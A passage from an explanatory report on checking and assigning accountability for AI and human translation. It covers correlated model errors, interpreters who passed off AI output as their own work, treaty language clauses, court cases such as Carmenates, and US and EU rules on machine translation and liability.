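*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence: ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three older models in a forecasting test. Those figures are a poor guide to translation, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

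Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so comparing the output of two translation systems may become less useful as the systems improve.

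These figures allow a rough estimate. If two systems each get 2% of passages wrong, their errors have a correlation of 0.39, and they make the same error in 60% of the passages both get wrong, then about 0.5% of all passages contain an error that comparison cannot reveal. Comparing the two translations would expose about three-quarters of the first system's errors. The Pali results suggest that comparison could do better. Matching errors may also be less common in translation, because a translation can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

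### Comparing, combining or using a better checker

Finding an error by comparison is harder in practice, because two good translations also differ. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three cheaper models each translated 15,493 Pali passages. A program then measured how much each translation differed in meaning from the other two. Reviewing the 20% that differed most would have caught about 41% of the major errors, twice as many as reviewing a random 20%. But only about six in every 100 translations reviewed would have contained a major error.

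Metzger got better results by having three stronger models score each translation against the original. In a sample enriched with likely errors, the worst-scoring 10% contained 82% of the major errors. This figure overstates how well the method works, because the same three models also decided which translations counted as errors. But the scores also matched Metzger's own judgements of 500 translations better than any other method he tried. Models of the same class as the translators were clearly worse at scoring. Someone who can afford one extra system is therefore probably better off with the best available checker than with a second translator of the same standard.

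Software can also merge several translations into one. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) describes a method in which a language model lists the strengths and weaknesses of each version and then writes a new one. The new version could be better than any of the originals, which isn't possible when the software only picks the best one. But a user who sees only the merged text doesn't learn that the systems disagreed. For anything important, the software should show the disagreement as well.

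### Interpreters who secretly read out AI output

A client who hires a human interpreter may still get a machine translation. *AI and Fraud in the Booth*, posted in November 2026 by rpstranslations on the blog The Professional Interpreter, describes two events where people hired as conference interpreters read AI translations aloud from their screens. The blogger heard about both events from colleagues. Interpreters in other booths noticed long delays, repeated mistakes in names and places, and cultural references that made no sense. They confronted the people using AI, who admitted it and reportedly boasted that AI let them sound like native speakers of both languages.

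The author also saw an interpreter work from a live transcript of the speech instead of from memory and notes. This is less serious because the interpreter still did the translating, but an error in the transcript could carry over into the translation.

The account of the two events is second-hand, names nobody and comes from a blog that campaigns against replacing interpreters. It shows that the practice is possible but not how common it is. The practice matters most to a client who hires a human to check an AI interpreter. If the human reads out the same model's output, the correlation between their errors is close to 1, and the client has paid for a second opinion without getting one. An interpreter who doesn't fully understand the speaker also can't tell when the model is wrong.

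A less blatant version may be more common, in which a human checker reads the machine's translation before listening to the original. The checker can then easily accept a plausible mistake. Listening first takes longer but keeps the checker's judgement more independent of the machine's output.

### When a second interpreter is worth the cost

A second AI system would add only about $2 an hour at OpenAI's price for live translation. In a live conversation, though, both systems have to finish a sentence before anyone can compare their translations, which lengthens a delay that is already several seconds. A second company also hears everything that is said. A second system isn't worthwhile for a simple exchange like buying a coffee.

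Using two translation systems is most useful for important written messages when no bilingual person is available. A tenant who receives a letter from her landlord can paste it into two services and compare the dates, amounts and conditions. Any difference shows her which sentence to ask about. If the translations match, she can be somewhat more confident, but she should not rely on that alone to sign anything that gives up her flat. Comparing two services is a more independent check than back-translation by a single system, which may hide that system's own mistake.

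Pairing an AI system with a human interpreter suits hospital instructions, contracts and long business meetings. The interpreter knows both languages and can settle disagreements, which two programs cannot do for a user who knows only one. Their weaknesses are also likely to differ, since an interpreter tires after half an hour and software doesn't. This is a reasonable expectation, but none of these studies measured how far human and machine errors overlap. The software also needs to be good in the language concerned. A program that makes as many mistakes as Azure did in Somali would constantly interrupt the interpreter with false alarms.

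Trials, asylum hearings and peace talks justify using two human interpreters, because someone could lose their freedom or their life over one wrong word, and somebody may have a reason to deceive. If deception is the main worry, the interpreters should have different employers. Two interpreters from the same ministry may share its aims, just as two AI models from the same company may follow the same instruction.

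NAJIT argues that courts should weigh the cost of a second interpreter against the cost of appeals and mistrials, which is sensible for a long trial. But Illinois Courts warn that there are too few certified interpreters to provide a team every time, and this shortage will get worse if fewer people learn languages. NAJIT suggests that a second interpreter can join by video. If even that is impossible on the day, as it may be for a rare language, the court should at least record the original speech so that an interpreter elsewhere can check it before the verdict.

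## Accountability: who answers for a bad translation

A recording can help show who got a sentence wrong, but it doesn't make anyone pay for the damage. Suppose the buyer recorded her conversation with the seller, and a bilingual friend confirms that the translation left out the "if". She still has no goods in April, and whether she can recover her losses depends on existing law or on what she and the seller agreed beforehand.

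Holding someone to account for a translation takes four things:

1. A record of both the original and the translation.
2. A person or organisation that has to answer for the translation.
3. A standard for judging whether it was good enough.
4. A consequence if it was not.

Each part depends on the others. A perfect recording does little to help the buyer if the app's terms don't promise accuracy, and a heavy penalty deters nobody if no record survives.

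### Oaths, codes and penalties

Court interpreters come close to having all four. American federal courts require interpreters to swear or affirm that they will translate truly. Mikkelson explains that American interpreters count as officers of the court and that NAJIT's code requires them to report anything that stops them from working accurately, such as tiredness or unfamiliar terms. In England, an interpreter who knowingly mistranslates evidence commits perjury and can go to prison for up to seven years.

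The weakest part of accountability is often the record of what was said. American court transcripts normally contain only the English, so a witness's own words are lost unless somebody records them. A 2010 European Union directive on criminal cases requires countries to note that an interpreter took part in questioning, but not to keep a record of the original words. Without them, a prosecutor can hardly prove that a translation was wrong, let alone that the interpreter knew it was.

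The duty to report problems also fails if the interpreter doesn't notice them. In 1981, Iqbal Begum, a Pakistani woman living in Birmingham, pleaded guilty to murdering her husband. The Court of Appeal set the conviction aside in 1985 because she had not properly understood the proceedings through her interpreter. By then she had spent about four years in prison.

Sometimes there is clear evidence of bad interpreting, but nobody answers for it. At Nelson Mandela's memorial service in December 2013, Thamsanqa Jantjie stood beside Barack Obama and other leaders and made gestures that deaf viewers recognised at once as meaningless. Recordings were available worldwide. South Africa's deaf federation had already complained about his work at an earlier event, but he was hired again, and a deputy minister said the owners of the company that supplied him had "vanished into thin air". A complaint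 protects the next client only if somebody keeps a register of interpreters and can remove people from it. Court certification schemes can do this, but anyone hiring on the open market has to make their own enquiries.

### Treaties that decide whose words count

Governments often deal with the risk of a bad translation by agreeing in a treaty which language version, known as the authoritative text, will settle a dispute.

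In May 1889, Italy and the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. In the Italian version of Article 17, Menelik "consents" to use the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers. In the Amharic version, he may do so if he wishes. Italy told the other European powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate. Menelik found out when he wrote to Queen Victoria and the German emperor, who answered that he should write to them through Italy.

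The treaty could not settle the argument, because it declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority. Menelik renounced it in 1893. Italy went to war and lost thousands of soldiers at Adwa in March 1896, and the peace treaty that October cancelled Wuchale. The historian Sven Rubenson blamed the Italian negotiator, Pietro Antonelli, for the difference between the texts, but Carlo Giglio disputed this. Italy wanted an empire in East Africa anyway, so a better translation might only have postponed the war.

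Britain protected itself against translation errors in its 1858 Treaty of Tientsin with China. Under Article 50, Britain would treat the English text as correct if it differed from the Chinese, both in the treaty and in future official letters. British officials could therefore read their rights in their own language, while Chinese officials had to find out what the English meant. In 1862, the Chinese government opened a college in Beijing to train its own interpreters.

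Such a clause works only if someone invokes it. France's 1858 treaty made the French text decisive, but the permission to buy land that Delamarre reportedly added to the Chinese text in 1860 stayed in use because France gained from it.

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets today's general rule for treaties in several languages. Each version the parties have adopted has equal authority unless they agree otherwise. Anyone interpreting the treaty presumes that its terms mean the same in every version. If a difference remains after the ordinary methods of interpretation, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

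The International Court of Justice used this rule in 2001. Two years earlier, it had ordered the United States to try to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while it heard Germany's case. Arizona executed him the same day. The United States argued that such orders were not binding, and the English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", but the French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The court reasoned that the statute exists to let it settle disputes, which it cannot do if a country may ignore its orders before it rules, so it held that the orders were binding.

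Each arrangement puts the risk on someone different:

| Arrangement | Example | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One side's language decides | Tientsin, 1858 | The other side |
| Both languages count equally | Wuchale, 1889 | Both, and often the weaker side if no court can rule |
| A third language decides | Japan and South Korea, 1965 | Both, since each needs a translator |

A third language is fairer, but it doesn't guarantee clarity. In the 1965 treaty between Japan and South Korea, the English text prevails, and it describes the agreements by which Japan took over Korea as "already null and void". South Korea takes this to mean that the agreements were void from the beginning, while Japan takes it to mean that they were void by 1965.

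A contract clause that makes the English version decisive favours whichever of the seller and the buyer reads English. The other should pay for a careful translation before signing. Many websites set the same rule when they offer machine translation "for convenience" but say that only the original counts. This puts the risk on the readers least able to check the translation, who never negotiated the clause and may have read the clause itself in machine translation.

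### "See" or "search"

On 12 December 2018, Pennsylvania state trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates for driving too close to a lorry. Carmenates spoke only Spanish, so the two passed Hoy's phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate, which stopped listening whenever one of them paused.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (2021), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania relied partly on the patrol car's recording. The translation app left many of Carmenates' answers untranslated and turned others into nonsense such as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The officer, Hoy, had a Spanish consent form in his car but never offered it. He asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said yes and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed at a black duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. The bags contained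 about 39 pounds of marijuana.

Carmenates testified that he had taken "see" literally, and that he obeyed the gestures because he didn't think he could refuse. The trial judge excluded the drugs from evidence, and the prosecution appealed.

The appeal court decided the case twice, with opposite results. In *Com. v. Carmenates, V* (2020), three judges found the consent valid. They thought the app had let the two men understand each other well enough, and that Carmenates showed his consent by opening the bag. They stressed that Hoy had returned Carmenates's documents before asking, although in their own account of the evidence, Hoy asked first. The court withdrew this opinion, and a panel of nine judges heard the case again.

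In December 2021, the larger panel upheld the trial judge. It took the gestures as a sign that communication had failed. This reading is more convincing, because opening the bag showed that Carmenates knew what Hoy wanted, but not that he knew he could say no. The judges also considered it critical that Hoy, who had admitted that the app was sometimes inaccurate, ignored the written form and chose a vaguer word than "search". The trial judge had other reasons too, since Hoy had kept Carmenates standing in the cold without a jacket and never told him he could refuse.

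All four parts of accountability were present. The camera had recorded both the Spanish and the app's output, whereas nobody in Cruz-Zamora's case could show what the trooper had typed. The prosecution had to prove that the consent was knowing and voluntary. It lost its evidence because it could not do so, but Google did not have to answer for anything.

Other police officers have faced lighter consequences for a poor translation. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports that on 1 October 2021, a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed that Google Translate was inadequate in a similar search but refused to exclude the fentanyl the officer had found. Biel says that a ruling from the same court on the same date found the evidence deficient, but does not mention the refusal to exclude the fentanyl.

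### What the law requires of machine translation in December 2026

The most specific American rule is the federal health department's (HHS) *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money.

The current text, in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

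- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions. For speech, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rule requires interpreting. In an emergency, it may rely on an unqualified relative until an interpreter arrives, but the rule has no such exception for unreviewed machine translation.

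Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the department's reason for the rule, which is that every study it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That judgment still looks right for Somali, but Azure matched professional translators in Spanish at the Seattle hospital, and the rule treats all languages alike. A hospital that cannot get a Spanish sheet reviewed by the evening may give the family an English one, which is probably worse for them.

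The requirement is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but HHS (2026) explained in June that the judgment covers only the provisions that widened the definition of sex discrimination. The official text still contained the translation requirement in late July 2026.

Other American protections have weakened. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 25-year-old order on services for people with limited English. In guidance issued that July, the Justice Department told federal agencies to cut multilingual services they consider non-essential and encouraged them to use AI and machine translation responsibly to save money. The guidance contains nothing as specific as the health rule's requirement for human review. The National Immigration Law Center replied in *Trump Administration's Attempts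 to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) that the underlying civil rights law still applies.

That law is mainly Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin in programs that receive federal money. Its regulations used to cover policies that harmed a group unintentionally. DOJ (2025) rescinded that part of its regulations in December, and HHS did the same in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, only the government had been able to enforce these provisions since a Supreme Court decision in 2001. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with such claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

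This matters for translation software because a hospital seldom means to discriminate against Somalis when it buys a program that translates Somali badly. NHeLP, which campaigns for access to health care, objected that the Justice Department had removed a tool against this kind of unintended harm. The Section 1557 rule still protects patients, but they depend largely on HHS to enforce it.

American courts and immigration offices still rely on people. A program can't take the oath that federal courts require of interpreters, so it could not interpret for a witness under the present rules. Immigration regulations require the translator of a foreign-language document to certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that he is competent to translate. He doesn't need professional qualifications, and nothing stops him from signing a machine's draft.

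The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that help judges decide cases or officials assess asylum claims. It exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and Recital 53, in the Act's introduction, gives the "translation of initial documents" as an example. The developer has to document why its system qualifies for the exemption. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

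The exemption makes sense for sorting foreign-language files, since an official can order a proper translation of anything important. It makes less sense when the initial document is an asylum seeker's written account of why she fled. If the software changes "March" to "May", her interview will contradict the translated statement, and the official may conclude that she is lying. The recital also does not specify whether live interpreting at the interview would count as preparatory.

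Since June 2026, EU rules have also required officials to make audio recordings of asylum interviews, which lets someone check the interpreting later. The 2010 directive gives suspects a right to interpreting good enough for a fair trial and lets them complain if the interpreting falls short, but it was written before anyone seriously proposed using machines. Biel reports that a Polish ministry has since recommended automatic interpreting in court, based on claims Biel calls unsubstantiated, and that Greece and the Czech Republic have similar initiatives.

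### Can something be responsible if nobody can punish it?

Philosophers have argued that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that the makers of such a machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them. Writing about autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow (2007) added that the machine cannot be blamed either, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.

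Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, also wants a human to be responsible, but for a different reason. He separates the task of translating from the responsibility of a translator. A program completes the task if its output is grammatical and conveys the meaning well enough. A responsible translator must also understand both languages, and Chen argues that we have no reliable way to tell whether a program does. Correct output isn't enough to show understanding; he notes that when a chatbot passes a test meant to detect intelligence, researchers tend to conclude that the test was flawed. Trust therefore has to come from the people who edit the text before and after the program translates it.

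Part of Chen's case is out of date. He cites Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 claim that no machine could translate "the box was in the pen", where "pen" means a child's playpen, because that takes general knowledge of the world. Current language models translate such sentences easily, but Chen could reply that only their output has become more correct.

The bigger difficulty is that the person who understands a translation may not be the one who answers for it. Li Zibiao understood everything Macartney said, but Macartney had no way to hold him to account. A hospital director who reads no Somali can still compensate a family for a wrong dose in a Somali leaflet. Understanding helps prevent errors, because a translator who knows he has misunderstood can stop and ask, but it matters much less for deciding who pays compensation afterwards.

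Courts cannot send a company to prison, but they do fine companies and make them pay damages, so the argument from punishment is also weaker than it looks. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own advice.

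Making the company pay for a bad translation compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer to blame. There may be no wrongdoer after a human interpreter's honest error either. Where the law makes people pay only if they were careless, nobody owes anything to the family of a child injured because of a mistranslated leaflet if the developer and the hospital were both careful. Legislators can close this gap by making one of them pay regardless of fault.

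### Who should pay

The main candidates are the provider, which supplies the software, and the deployer, such as a hospital or police force, which uses it to communicate with other people. A third option is to require a qualified human to sign each translation.

Only the provider can correct the model for everyone. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive requires member states to treat software as a product, so people can claim for injuries from a defective program without proving the maker was careless. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the buyer with her missing goods. Courts will also have to decide whether one wrong sentence makes a translation program defective.

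One objection to making providers liable is that they don't know how people will use a translation. The same program translates "thank you" and the dose of a heart drug. A firm that charges $2 an hour cannot cover million-dollar claims without raising its prices or banning medical use. It might also drop the languages it translates worst, which would leave some speakers of those languages with no translation service.

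The deployer does know what is at stake, and it can call an interpreter or use a form that someone has already checked. Some invented figures show how liability could guide a hospital better than a blanket rule. Suppose that a human review costs $60 per leaflet, and that a harmful mistake costs the patient $50,000 on average:

| | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unreviewed leaflet does harm | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
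| Average harm per leaflet | $10 | $250 |
| Average cost to the hospital if it pays for all harm | $10 | $250 |
| Average cost if one injured patient in ten claims successfully | $1 | $25 |

A hospital that pays for all the harm saves money by reviewing the Somali leaflets but not the Spanish ones, which seems sensible. If only one injured patient in ten succeeds with a claim, the hospital saves money by reviewing neither. The second case is more realistic, because a family that reads only the Somali leaflet may never learn that it differed from the English. A deployer such as a hospital also cannot repair the model, and it may respond to the risk of lawsuits by not translating at all.

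Having a person sign the translation would satisfy Chen and give the patient someone to complain to. Biel argues that many legal systems keep certified human translators for this reason. One objection is that this adds cost and delay. The signature may also mean little. Biel cites surveys of lawyers in Greece and Canada who regularly use free translation software, many of whom correct its output barely or not at all. A translator paid a low rate to correct machine output has little time to do better. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

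When a hospital, court or police force uses AI translation, it should answer first for errors, because it chose the software and the injured person knows who it is. It can then claim against the provider if the model was at fault, more easily than a patient could. Requiring a translator to sign off on each translation would be absurd for a driver arranging a pickup, but it is worth the money for leaflets that thousands of people will read and for documents that decide someone's rights, as long as the translator has time to read both versions.

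Patients don't bring claims over every bad translation, so regulators could have bilingual reviewers check a sample of each hospital's translations. This would work best if the hospital kept the originals.

### Keeping a record without exposing the conversation

A record of a translated conversation can protect one person by making errors traceable, but endanger another if it leaks. An asylum seeker may name relatives who are still in the country she fled. They could suffer if her interview leaks, and she may say less if she fears a leak. But she also has the most to lose from a mistranslation that nobody can trace. Professional interpreters usually destroy their notes after a confidential meeting, and the US health rule requires language services to protect patients' privacy. Biel warns that a translator who uploads a privileged document to a public AI service may breach a confidentiality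 agreement or data protection law.

Keeping records of published translations, such as NHK's subtitles, doesn't conflict with privacy, because anyone can keep a copy. A hospital can likewise archive every version of a standard leaflet without recording anything about a patient.

The record of a private conversation is safer with the people talking than with the translation provider, which could alter it. A seller and a buyer could each keep a copy on their phones. An asylum seeker's lawyer could keep one alongside the official recording.

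Two people who don't trust each other's copies can use a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one word of the recording produces a different code, and nobody can work out the conversation from the code alone. The seller and the buyer would exchange codes as soon as they finished talking. If they disagreed in April, each could show that their file had not changed since the exchange. The code doesn't prove that the recording was complete, so both should check that it captured the original speech as well as the translations.

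They also need to agree when to delete the files. A month would have been too short for them, since the dispute began only after March. It would make sense to keep the recording until the goods have arrived and the time for legal claims has run out. A court could still order them to hand it over before then, regardless of their phone settings.
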